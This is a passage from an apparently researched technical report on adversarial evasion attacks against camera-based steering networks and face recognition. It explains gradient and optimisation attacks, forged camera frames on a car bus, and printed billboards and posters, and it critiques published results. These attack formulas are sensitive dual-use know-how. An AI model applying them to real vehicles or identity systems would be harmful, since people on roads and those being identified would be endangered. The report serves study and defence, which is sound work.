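# Evasion attacks on vision systems in self-driving cars and face recognition

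## What is an evasion attack on a vision system?

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong output. It leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training data or the model's parameters during training. The input to a vision system is an image or a stream of images, and an adversarial example is an image deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output. The difference between the altered image and the original is called the perturbation. It can be too faint for a person to notice or as obvious as a sticker on a road sign.

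Such attacks matter most when decisions based on camera images have serious consequences, and much of the research concerns cars that steer by camera and systems that identify people by their faces. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) altered the camera images from which two neural networks predict how far to turn the wheel. In *Attacks on State-of-the-Art Face Recognition using Attentional Adversarial Attack Generative Network*, Song, Wu and Yang (2018) trained one network to alter an image of a face so that another network misidentifies it as a chosen other person. "Attentional" refers to layers in the attacking network that weigh some parts of the image data more heavily than others. Both groups attacked research models on stored images, and neither tested a car or a face recognition product.

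### From pixels to an answer

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one, usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. In vision networks, many of the layers are convolutional, meaning that they slide a small filter across the image and record how strongly each patch matches it.

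The output depends on the task. In regression it is a quantity on a continuous scale. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a network to turn the raw pixels from one front-facing camera directly into a steering command, using only the human driver's steering as the training signal. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017) lists the layers of the resulting system, PilotNet: one that normalises the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The network outputs a single number, the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero on a straight road and grows as the bend tightens.

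In classification, the output is one of a fixed set of labels. Chernikova and colleagues, for example, gave their steering networks a last layer with three outputs, for left, straight and right. A function called softmax turns the three raw scores, or logits, into positive numbers that sum to one, and the network chooses the direction with the largest number. To change that choice, an attacker has to alter the image enough to cross the boundary between two labels. A regression output shifts a little with every change to the image, so anyone reporting an attack on a regression network has to say how large an error counts as success. Without that definition, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker sought, means little.

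Face recognition works differently because the system must handle people who were not in its training data. The network computes a face embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, and the system compares embeddings. With ArcFace, a common training method, developers first train the network to sort photographs by identity, then discard the sorting layer and keep the part that computes the embedding. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026), which borrows the method for heartbeat recordings, explains the procedure plainly. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which treats each embedding as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With embeddings of only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8)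 and (0.8, −0.6) score 0.

The system declares two faces the same person when their similarity exceeds a decision threshold. *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration* (2019) describes one way to set a threshold on the angle between embeddings, which is to choose the value that gives the best accuracy on a set of test pairs. An attacker may attempt either impersonation or dodging. Impersonation means being recognised as a chosen other person, so the attacker must raise the similarity to that person's embedding above the threshold. Dodging means not being recognised as oneself, which only requires lowering the similarity to one's own stored photograph below the threshold. Dodging should generally be easier, since the attacker can move their embedding in any direction away from the stored one.

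### Why a small change can be enough

A toy model shows how small changes to many pixels can add up. It takes a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels and computes a steering angle, in degrees, as a weighted sum of the 10,000 brightness values. Half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every other pixel by the same amount, roughly two and a half steps on the usual 256-level scale. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 degrees to the angle, but all 10,000 together add 1 degree. If the attacker instead chooses at random whether to brighten or darken each pixel, the effects mostly cancel and the angle typically changes by about 0.01 degrees.

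The standard measure of such changes is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. Here it is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01², which is 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white also gives an L2 distance of 1, but in the toy model it moves the steering by only 0.01 degrees. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general effect as ε × m × n, where ε is the change per pixel, m the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels even when the change to each one stays the same. In a 200 by 200 image with the same change per pixel and weights of the same size, the attacker could turn the wheel by 4 degrees.

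A real network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given image it often behaves much like one. The gradient plays the part of the weights: it lists how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train the network, also computes this gradient. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step along it,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J),

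where x is the image and J the model's error on the correct answer. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors, a step of ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, because in a non-linear model it shifts as the image does.

Two research groups independently developed gradient attacks in 2013, but the field is older. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to histories that begin with deep learning, because researchers had shown by 2004 that a few well-chosen word changes get spam past a linear filter, and fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material had fooled fingerprint readers even earlier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, used gradients to make a classifier read a "3" as a "7" and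 to get malicious PDF files past a detector. Adding as few as 5 to 10 keywords was enough to evade a linear detector. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used gradients to fool deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 distance that yields a chosen wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published at a security conference in 2017, refined that search into an attack that many later studies adapted. Their attack succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

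Random noise is much less effective than a perturbation aimed at the model. In the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in two small networks, while perturbations of about 0.06 by the same measure, aimed at those networks, caused errors on every image. Researchers disagree about why trained models are so vulnerable. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the inputs that cause errors lie in rare pockets that random sampling seldom hits. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ordinary linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to explain the errors. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists as a possible explanation that models rely on image features that people do not use. In the PDF experiments, neural networks at first looked much harder to attack than simpler models, because the gradient was close to zero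 over wide regions and the search stalled. The search worked far better once Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew it towards legitimate files, so the failure of one gradient attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

L2 figures also need careful reading, because Szegedy and colleagues divided the sum of squared pixel changes by the number of pixels before taking the square root. Their 0.065 on a 784-pixel digit therefore corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.8. Other studies count the altered pixels (L0) or report the largest change to any single pixel (L∞). Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three measures, say that none perfectly measures what a person would notice.

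### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including the weights needed to compute a gradient directly. This assumption is generous to the attacker, and according to NIST the main reason for making it is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker has access to the model's outputs at most. If those outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. If they include only labels, the attacker can still trace the decision boundary by trial and error. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST, which is few for an online service that answers automatically but many for a system at a guarded door. Biggio and Roli add that black-box attackers seldom know nothing about the model. Anyone attacking a face recogniser,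 for example, knows that it was trained on faces and takes pixels as input.

The other black-box method needs no queries to the target. The attacker builds or downloads a surrogate model that is open to inspection, designs an adversarial example against it, and hopes the example transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. This can work very well. In the PDF experiments, a surrogate trained on only 100 files, a fifth the size of the target's training set, let the attack succeed almost as often as full knowledge did. But transfer can also fail. Among the six small digit models of Szegedy and colleagues, the share of examples made for one model that another misclassified ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. A white-box success rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate an outsider would get.

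### Where the attacker acts

There are three routes into a vision system, and they ask very different things of the attacker.

The attacker can alter the image data after it leaves the camera. Chernikova and colleagues assume an attacker who has taken over one of a car's electronic control units and uses it to send false camera messages over the internal network, which does not check who sent them. In face recognition, feeding false images into the system after the camera is called an injection attack. The attacker controls every pixel, so the faint perturbations of the toy model apply directly. An intruder with that much access may well have cruder options, so the reason to make only a faint change is to stay hidden from people and anomaly-detection software.

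The attacker can instead alter an object in the scene, without tampering with the electronics. Stickers on road signs and printed spectacle frames are the classic examples. Showing a false or altered face to a camera is called a presentation attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on the perception systems of automated vehicles, sorts 20 attack methods partly by the medium they use, including stickers, three-dimensional objects and lasers. The altered object has to keep fooling the system as distance, angle and light change, and it can change only part of the image. However, a sticker can be plainly visible as long as nobody finds it odd, so its L2 distance is a poor measure of how suspicious it looks.

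Finally, the attacker can disturb the camera itself. Sound can shake the parts that stabilise the image, and electromagnetic interference can corrupt the signal on its way from the sensor. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) examines electromagnetic interference in traffic scenes. *SoK* (2025), an end-to-end analysis of sensor attacks on vehicles, rates both acoustic and electromagnetic attacks as having limited feasibility in the real world.

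### One frame or a whole drive

In a self-driving car, a wrong model output does not necessarily cause a driving error. In an open-loop test, researchers run the model on recorded images and compare its outputs with what the human driver did. The outputs cannot change the recorded car's path. In a closed-loop test, the outputs control the car, in simulation or on a road, and so change the images the camera captures next.

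*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) measured how well offline tests predict driving performance and found the link surprisingly weak. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that across the 45 models, the correlation between squared steering error and driving success was only 0.39, although other error measures did better, at above 0.6. Part of the reason is that the average error can be the same for a car that wobbles around its path and for one that steers steadily to one side and crashes. Changing the steering in a single frame may therefore achieve nothing, so an attacker may achieve far more by holding the same bias for many frames.

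Better models have not closed the gap between results on recorded frames and results in driving. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading driving models on turns at junctions. The four with scores on recorded frames succeeded there in 86–95% of cases. When the models drove the car through simulated junctions, the six passed 36% of the turns on average. These tests involved no attacker, but they show where one might find a weakness. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entry to a junction, towards its weaker side, made the three models tested this way fail roughly a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Shifting it sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect, and on straight road most models steer a drifting car back. A small error can therefore grow or be corrected as the car drives, and tests on stored images can't show which will happen.

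### Four kinds of target

The evidence from an evasion attack depends heavily on the target. The easiest target is a research model tested on stored images, where the experimenter controls everything and a success shows that the weakness exists in that model. Testing a full system in simulation adds the closed loop, in which the system's actions affect what it sees next. It often also includes the other software between the network's output and the wheels, but the scenery is artificial. Researchers who test a product face the maker's sensors, thresholds and extra checks, usually without seeing the model's weights, though they still choose the test conditions.

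The remaining kind is a product that someone attacks in real use, for gain. These attacks tend to differ from laboratory ones. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that relied partly on image classification. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without computing gradients.

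## How can a small change to a camera image alter the steering angle?

Chernikova and colleagues took their images from a competition that the online school Udacity ran in 2016. Entrants had to predict the human driver's steering angle at a given moment from one picture taken by the car's centre camera. The dataset holds 33,608 pictures with their steering angles, negative for left and positive for right. The researchers cropped each picture from 640 by 480 pixels to 640 by 280, then shrank it to 128 by 128.

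The recorded steering angles are divided by 25. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), which tested other networks on the same data, explains that the car steers at most 25 degrees either way, so every scaled angle should fall between −1 and 1. The values that Chernikova and colleagues list run from −2.05 to 1.9, which casts doubt on converting them back to degrees by multiplying by 25. However, they appear to use this conversion, and this report uses it to give their results in degrees.

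### The networks and the attacker

The first of the two networks, Epoch, is a copy of a competition entry. It has three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 25 million parameters. The second is modeled on NVIDIA's steering network, but its first fully connected layer is smaller to speed up training. It still has 467 million parameters.

In the first task, both networks had to classify each picture as "left", "right" or "straight". A scaled angle of more than 0.15 (3.75 degrees) to either side counted as "left" or "right", and anything smaller as "straight". By this rule, 70% of the pictures were "straight", 15% "left" and 15% "right", so a program that always answered "straight" would already be correct 70% of the time. Epoch was correct 90% of the time and the NVIDIA-style network 86%. For the second task, predicting the angle itself, the researchers report results only for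 Epoch. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and true scaled angles, was 0.03.

The attack is white-box and assumes that a hijacked control unit sends forged camera messages over the car's internal network, the CAN bus. The researchers did not build this route. A classic CAN bus carries at most a million bits a second, while one uncompressed 640 by 480 colour frame takes about 7.4 million bits. A real intruder would probably need a faster link or access to the computer that receives the images, but the mathematics of the attack is the same wherever the intruder gets in.

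### Two optimisation problems

For the direction labels, Chernikova and colleagues adapted the attack of Carlini and Wagner. The attacker starts from an image x, picks a wrong direction t, and looks for the perturbation σ that solves the following problem, which Chernikova and colleagues also set out on a conference poster:

minimise ‖σ‖₂ + c · f(x + σ), with every value of x + σ between 0 and 1,

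where f(x + σ) = max(0, largest logit among the other directions − logit of t).

The first term, ‖σ‖₂, is the L2 distance. The second term measures how far the network still is from giving the wrong answer the attacker wants. Suppose the logits are 1 for left, 4 for straight and 0.5 for right, and the attacker wants "left". Then f is 4 − 1 = 3. As the attack changes the image, the logit for "left" rises relative to the others and f shrinks. f reaches zero when the "left" logit equals the highest of the others, and it stays at zero if "left" rises further, so the attack gains nothing by raising it more. The limits of 0 and 1 keep every pixel value within the valid brightness range.

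An attacker can't use gradient search directly on the requirement that the label be "left", because the label jumps from one value to another and so has no useful gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the requirement with a smoother function that reaches zero when the attack succeeds. They list seven candidates for this function, including f.

The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is tiny, the penalty for changing the picture outweighs the gain, so the best perturbation is close to zero. If c is large, the attack succeeds but alters the picture more than it needs to. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger perturbations. Attackers usually search for the smallest c that works by halving and doubling it, as the manual *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox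 v1.0.0* (2018) describes for a version of the attack that squares the distance. Chernikova and colleagues ran nine steps of such a search, starting from 0.001.

For the steering angle there is no wrong label to aim at, so they changed the second term:

minimise ‖σ‖₂ − c · g(x + σ, y), with every value of x + σ between 0 and 1,

where g(x + σ, y) = (F(x + σ) − y)².

Here F is the angle the network predicts and y is the angle the human driver chose. The minus sign means that a larger steering error lowers the total, so the search balances the size of the perturbation against the size of the error. Unlike f, g gives the search no natural stopping point, because a bigger error is always better for the attacker, so where the search settles depends only on c. The researchers chose c = 100 as the most acceptable compromise.

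Because g squares the error, its gradient is 2(F(x + σ) − y) times the gradient of the predicted angle. When the prediction is exactly right, this gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. When the prediction is slightly off, the gradient points towards a larger error in the same direction. The attacker therefore can't choose whether to push the steering left or right, though someone trying to run a car off a particular side of the road would presumably want to.

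### Results for the three directions

The researchers took 300 pictures from the three classes and altered each one to produce each of the two wrong directions, which gave 600 adversarial images. Every attempt succeeded when the perturbation had no limit. That alone means little, since an attacker could then replace the picture with one of a different bend. The L2 distance at which the attack success rate reached 100% is more informative. It was 0.82 for Epoch and 121.01 for the NVIDIA-style network.

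A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 values. A distance of 0.82 spread evenly over them changes each value by 0.0037, or about one level on the usual 256-level scale, which nobody would see. For Epoch, a change this small is enough to turn any of the three answers into any other. At a distance of 0.75, the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well the network separates the classes, fell from 1 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. A perfect score before the attack is odd for a network with 90% accuracy, and may mean that the test pictures were easier than average.

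The NVIDIA-style figure of 121 is hard to believe. Spread evenly over the same number of values, it is a change of 0.55 per value, more than half the range from black to white. Turning a uniformly mid-grey picture black gives a distance of only 111. Yet Chernikova and colleagues describe the altered pictures for both networks as very similar to the originals, only darker. They may have measured this network's perturbations on the scale from 0 to 255. The distance would then be 0.47 on the scale from 0 to 1, smaller than Epoch's.

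That is a guess, but it matters because the researchers conjecture from the gap that the NVIDIA-style network resists better because it is more complex. Its size looks like a by-product of how they copied it. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* describes NVIDIA's network as moving its filters two pixels at a time in the first three layers, which roughly halves the height and width of the data at each layer. Without those steps, a 128 by 128 picture leaves the last convolutional layer as 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 numbers, and connecting them to the 582 units of the next layer takes 467 million weights, which matches the published total. With the steps, the same connection would need about 3 million. So even if 121 is right, it applies to an unusual network and is weak evidence about NVIDIA's design.

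The conjecture has some support from *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020). They tried five attacks on three steering networks and found that a more complicated network withstood a simple gradient attack. The other four attacks, however, had high success rates against all three networks.

Producing one adversarial image took about 5 seconds for Epoch and 25 seconds for the other network. A moving car's camera captures many frames in that time, so the attack as tested works only on stored images.

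### Results for the steering angle

The researchers tested the regression attack on 100 pictures and compared the squared error before and after. The table gives the percentiles, and one column lists the square root of each ratio to show how much the error in the angle itself grew. Each column is ranked separately, so a row does not describe a single picture.

| Percentile | Growth in squared error | Growth in angle error | L2 distance |
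|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.19 times | 1.1 times | 0.007 |
| 25th | 1.38 times | 1.2 times | 0.02 |
| 50th | 2.43 times | 1.6 times | 0.05 |
| 75th | 6.31 times | 2.5 times | 0.29 |
| 90th | 20.88 times | 4.6 times | 0.57 |

The attack increased the squared error by a factor of up to 69, the figure given in the paper's abstract. This corresponds to an angle error about 8 times as large. The perturbations are extremely faint. Their median distance, 0.05, is equivalent to changing 163 of the 49,152 values by one grey level each. Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so rounding could erase part of such a change, but the study did not test this.

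A ratio also doesn't show how large the original error was. If an attack increases the network's error from 0.1 to 0.8 degrees, the squared error grows 64-fold, but the steering barely changes. Chernikova and colleagues report a largest squared error of 0.002 without the attack and 0.014 with it. Taking square roots and multiplying by 25 gives 1.1 and 3.0 degrees. Since no error under attack exceeded 3.0 degrees, the image whose squared error grew 69-fold must have started with an error of less than 0.4 degrees.

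A three-degree change in steering held through a bend could matter a great deal, but it is smaller than the network's typical error. Epoch's reported mean squared error over the whole dataset is 0.03, which corresponds to a typical miss of 4.3 degrees. That doesn't fit the maximum of 0.002 on the test pictures unless the researchers picked pictures that the network handled unusually well, or the two figures use different scales.

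The numbers in the one printed example also don't agree with each other. The network predicted −4.25 degrees for the original picture and −2.25 for the altered one, with squared errors of 0.0016 and 0.05. Because the angles are scaled by 1/25, the first error means the prediction was 1 degree off, so the true angle was either −3.25 or −5.25 degrees. If it was −5.25, the altered prediction was 3 degrees off, for a squared error of 0.0144. If it was −3.25, the squared error stayed at 0.0016. Neither matches the printed 0.05. A lost minus sign would nearly explain it, since an altered prediction of +2.25 against a true angle of −3.25 gives 0.048, but that is more than three times the stated maximum. Since 0.0144 agrees with that maximum, most likely the 0.05 is a mistake and the example shows the attack at its strongest, shifting the prediction by 2 degrees on a picture where the network was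 already 1 degree wrong.

The study's attack on Epoch's direction labels is convincing, but its attack on the steering angle is less so. A faint perturbation made the predicted angle less accurate, but by no more than about 3 degrees, according to the paper's figures.

### Earlier attacks on steering networks

Chernikova and colleagues claim too much when they call their work the first demonstration of such attacks on steering prediction and say they know of no earlier evasion attack on a convolutional network that performs regression.

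In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) trained three variants of NVIDIA's design on Udacity's pictures. They used gradients to alter a picture until one variant steered differently from the others. Starting from 2,000 pictures and changing only the overall brightness, they found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each network. In one case, a network correctly turned left in the original scene but turned right, into the guard rail, in a slightly darker version. In other runs, they covered parts of the picture with black rectangles to imitate dirt on the lens or someone blocking it.

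Tian and colleagues used no gradient and assumed no attacker. They applied nine kinds of everyday change, including rain, fog, blur and small rotations, to pictures for three competition entries, one of them Epoch. Their program looked for combinations of changes that activated parts of the network that earlier test pictures had not. Because the correct angle for an altered picture is not always known, they assumed that the car should steer much as before. They counted an error when the squared deviation from the human's angle exceeded five times the network's usual mean squared error. This gave 6,339 errors, 130 of which they rejected after checking by eye. Fog on a single network, Rambo, accounts for 4,112 of the total, and Epoch accounts for 393.

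Artificial fog also raised the mean squared error of Epoch, as trained by Tian and colleagues, from 0.10 to 0.18, although no one chose the fog to cause errors. *DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) optimised roadside billboards to shift the angle that steering networks predict, which is an evasion attack on a regression network.

In 2019, Chernikova and colleagues took up the narrower problem of finding the smallest change to an image that would produce a steering direction of the attacker's choice, and they measured how small that change could be. Pei and colleagues had looked for disagreement between networks, and Tian and colleagues for failures in realistic conditions, but neither group had searched for such a change.

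### Attacking while the car drives

The 2019 attack requires the human driver's steering angle, which exists only in a recording, and it takes seconds per frame. Wu, Yunas and colleagues removed both limitations in *Adversarial Driving* (2021). They attacked networks of NVIDIA's design while those networks were steering, in two simulators and on a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. They trained a separate network for each setting, using a total of 32,000 pictures of human driving.

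Their first attack computes a new perturbation for every frame. It takes the network's own output ŷ in place of the missing human angle, and takes one step along the gradient:

η = ε · sign(∇ŷ) to steer right, and η = −ε · sign(∇ŷ) to steer left.

This attack is the fast gradient sign method, except that it uses the gradient of the steering angle instead of the gradient of the error. The attacker can therefore choose whether the car steers left or right, which the squared error used by Chernikova and colleagues does not allow. The attack needs only one gradient per frame, which an ordinary processor can compute fast enough to keep up with the camera.

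In the second attack, the attacker prepares a single perturbation in advance and adds it to every frame. To build it, they go through a recorded drive repeatedly, adding the current perturbation to each frame. Whenever the network still steers to the side the attacker doesn't want, they find a small extra change that flips the direction and add a fraction of that change to the perturbation. They then trim the result so that no value exceeds ε. While the car is driving, the attacker needs neither the gradient nor the current frame.

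As a control, Wu and colleagues added or subtracted ε at random. The table shows the average change in steering over 800 attacks in one simulator. A steering value of −1 is full left and 1 is full right.

| ε | Random noise | One perturbation for all frames | New perturbation for each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0373 | 0.1448 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.1109 | 0.4779 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.1294 | 0.7329 |
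| 4 | 0.0150 | 0.1131 | 1.4895 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 0.1275 | 2.4469 |

The values of ε make sense only as grey levels out of 255. If so, changing every value in the image by one level moves the steering by almost a quarter of its whole range, about 240 times as far as random noise of the same size. For a colour image of 160 by 320 pixels, the toy model of a weighted sum would give a ratio of about 390, so adding up many tiny changes roughly explains the scale of the effect. But the model also predicts that ten times the change gives ten times the effect, while raising ε from 0.1 to 1 only about triples it.

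The perturbation for all frames stops improving at around ε = 2. Wu and colleagues explain that a pattern which pushes the steering to the right in one place can push it to the left in another, so a stronger pattern makes the steering vary more but doesn't push it consistently in one direction.

These figures also bear on the doubtful distance of 121. The network that Wu and colleagues attacked has about 2.9 million parameters, close to what NVIDIA's layout would give. At ε = 1 the perturbation has an L2 distance of about 1.5, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The resulting shift of 0.48 is three times the threshold of 0.15 that separated "straight" from a turn in the 2019 study. The pictures and the task differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that NVIDIA's design is hard to fool. (Wu and colleagues state an L2 limit of 0.03, which can't be right for these attacks.)

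With a new perturbation for each frame at ε = 1, the simulated car left the road within several seconds, while random noise of the same strength barely moved the steering. The common perturbation made the car hard to control in sharp corners, where it worked against the turn. Wu and colleagues don't count runs or crashes, so we don't know how often the attack takes the car off the road. All their detailed measurements come from one simulator, though they report that the networks in the other two settings, including the robot, were also vulnerable.

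The attacker still needs the network's weights, a way into the software that passes images to the network and, for the stronger attack, access to each frame before the network receives it. Wu and colleagues assumed a robot whose software lets an intruder publish false messages, and Chernikova and colleagues similarly assumed an unguarded data bus.

### Steering and speed together

A car that steers wrongly may still brake. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *UniAda*, attacked both controls with one perturbation τ for a whole video clip. For each control they used the loss

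L = (1/β) · exp(−d · (m(x + τ) − m(x)) / β),

where m is the network's output for that control, β a constant that they set to 2, and d either 1 or −1 according to the direction the attacker wants. The loss falls as the output moves the right way and rises steeply if it moves the wrong way. The exponential also makes the gradient smaller for frames on which the attack already works well, so the search spends more of its effort on the others. Adding up the losses over all frames and both controls gives the quantity to minimise.

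Steering and acceleration do not respond to an attack equally fast. In one clip, the acceleration error grew quickly at first while the steering hardly moved. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the weight of each control during the search, raising it for the one that lags. On CILRS, a network that drives in the simulator CARLA, the average steering error was 29.2 degrees with adjusted weights and 22.2 degrees with equal weights. Attacking both controls with adjusted weights also beat attacking steering alone, which gave 23.7 degrees, so attacking each control seems to strengthen the attack on the other.

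Zhang and colleagues tested three networks on 14 clips of 15 to 66 frames, always trying to make the car turn right and speed up. They changed no pixel value by more than 2 grey levels in the simulated images or 5 in the real ones. On the simulated clips, the steering error averaged 29.2 degrees for CILRS and 25.6 for CILR, a closely related network, with speed errors of 22.3 and 19.6 km/h. In one of those clips, where a car stops for a pedestrian, the attack on CILRS added 22.9 km/h. On real footage, the errors for the MotionTransformer network averaged 3.5 degrees and 11.0 km/h, despite the larger perturbation. They suggest that the effect was weaker partly because this network also takes in a record of the motion between frames, which they did not alter.

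Zhang and colleagues treat the steering output as radians, but CARLA takes steering commands as a fraction of full lock, from −1 to 1. The 29.2 degrees therefore represent about half of full lock, which is a violent swerve whatever the angle in degrees. The speeds are also converted from an acceleration command, and no car in the experiment sped up, because the tests were open-loop.

The word "universal" in the method's full title also overstates what the tests showed. Zhang and colleagues computed each perturbation from the frames of one clip and measured it on those same frames, so an attacker would need to know the scene in advance. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, prepared theirs from a recorded drive and then used it on a car that was driving. The perturbations Zhang and colleagues made for CILRS had only a weak effect on CILR, although CILRS is the same model with an added part that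 predicts speed. The effect was also weak for the two rival methods they compared.

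## Can objects by the road do the same, and does the car then leave its lane?

An attacker who puts up a poster by the road, instead of forging camera frames, can change only a small part of each image.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

*DeepBillboard*, by Zhou and colleagues, lists the other difficulties. The camera sees the billboard from a new distance and angle in every frame. Weather and time of day change its colours, and printers can't reproduce every colour exactly. A pattern too faint for people to notice may also be too faint for the camera. Worst of all, one printed image has to work in every frame, and the best pattern for a view from 30 metres may do nothing from 10 metres, or even push the steering the other way.

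The usual remedy is to optimise the average effect over many views, a method called expectation over transformation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, write the objective behind many road-sign attacks in roughly this form:

minimise, over p, the average of L(M(p, O, s, B)) for sizes s drawn from S.

Here p is the printed pattern and O the object that carries it. M pastes the pattern onto the object, scales the object to s pixels and places it in a background B. The loss L is low when the model outputs the wrong answer the attacker wants.

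Suppose one pattern shifts the steering by 10 degrees in a near view but by −4 and −3 degrees in two farther ones, while another shifts it by 4, 3 and 2 degrees in the same views. The search selects the second pattern because its average shift is larger, 3 degrees against 1, even though the first has the larger peak. The result depends on which views the attacker includes and how heavily the attacker weights each one.

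### Billboards and posters

Zhou and colleagues add up the steering errors over all the frames of a drive past the board:

minimise, over Δ, the sum over all frames i of −L(f(xᵢ + pᵢ(Δ)), Aᵢ).

Δ is the pattern on the board, pᵢ projects it onto the board's position in frame xᵢ, f is the steering network, and Aᵢ is the reference angle. The minus sign again makes the search favour large errors. Different frames need different changes to the same printed pixels. To reduce these conflicts, each frame may change only the k pixels that affect it most. A further term penalises colours that a printer can't produce. To correct for the light, the researchers first filmed a board of a single known colour and measured how the camera recorded it.

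They then put up a 6-by-4-foot board beside a straight campus road. A person drove past it at 20 mph (32 km/h) with a camera running, and the researchers later ran a steering network based on NVIDIA's design on the video. The table compares the average steering error they expected, based on pasting the pattern into earlier videos, with the average error the printed board caused.

| Conditions | Push to the left: expected | Push to the left: measured | Push to the right: expected | Push to the right: measured |
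|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 23.3° | 8.9° | 20.1° | 15.5° |
| Dusk | 42.3° | 26.4° | 26.5° | 8.5° |
| Cloudy | 9.7° | 4.9° | 20.4° | 11.4° |

Zhou and colleagues describe the loss as slight in many cases, but the printed board kept only 32% to 77% of the expected effect. Every board still pushed the steering in the intended direction. In digital tests on seven recorded scenes, the average error reached 41.9 degrees. The most resistant network was trained on images cropped to the road surface, and its average error in one scene was only 0.4 degrees. Zhou and colleagues credit the cropping in part, which is plausible because a billboard should have less effect on a network that pays little attention to the roadside.

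Their objective doesn't require the board to look like an ordinary advertisement. Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *PhysGAN*, added that requirement by using a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator draws a poster, and the discriminator tries to tell it from the original advertisement. The generator also receives features of a 20-frame video clip, which an encoder extracts using the convolutional layers of the steering network under attack. Its training minimises

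L_GAN + λ · β · exp(−ℓ(f(X), f(X′)) / β),

where L_GAN rewards resemblance to the original poster and λ sets the balance between the two aims. X is the original clip, X′ the same clip with the new poster, and ℓ the difference between the steering angles that the network f predicts for them. As that difference grows, the second term shrinks.

On recorded scenes, posters made using the whole clip caused peak errors of 11.6 to 17.7 degrees in a network of NVIDIA's design. A gradient attack on the same signs, computed from the middle frame alone, caused peak errors of only 2.9 to 8.0 degrees.

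For the outdoor test, Kong and colleagues printed two altered advertisements and filmed the approach from 70 feet (21 metres) at 20 mph. They had trained the steering network on drives past the original sign.

Over the 20 reported frames, the altered Apple poster caused an average error of 7.2 degrees and the altered McDonald's poster 4.8, while the original posters never caused more than 2.2. The error reached 19.17 degrees in the last frame before the car passed the McDonald's poster, a figure the paper's introduction wrongly gives as an average. In the first nine frames, when that poster was still small in the picture, the error stayed below 2.5 degrees.

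### From a wrong angle to a drift across the lane

Neither group had a self-driving car, so both inferred how the steering errors would affect one's path. Zhou and colleagues calculate the distance off course by multiplying the car's speed by the duration of the error and the sine of the error angle. By this formula, an error of 19.8 degrees at 20 mph takes the car a metre off course in a third of a second. The error exceeded that angle in 268 of their 900 test frames.

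The formula treats the steering angle as the direction in which the car travels. In fact, turning the steering wheel makes the car change direction gradually. The front wheels turn by a fraction of the steering-wheel angle, set by the steering ratio. For small angles and tyres that don't slip, the sideways shift is

y = v² · δ · t² / (2L),

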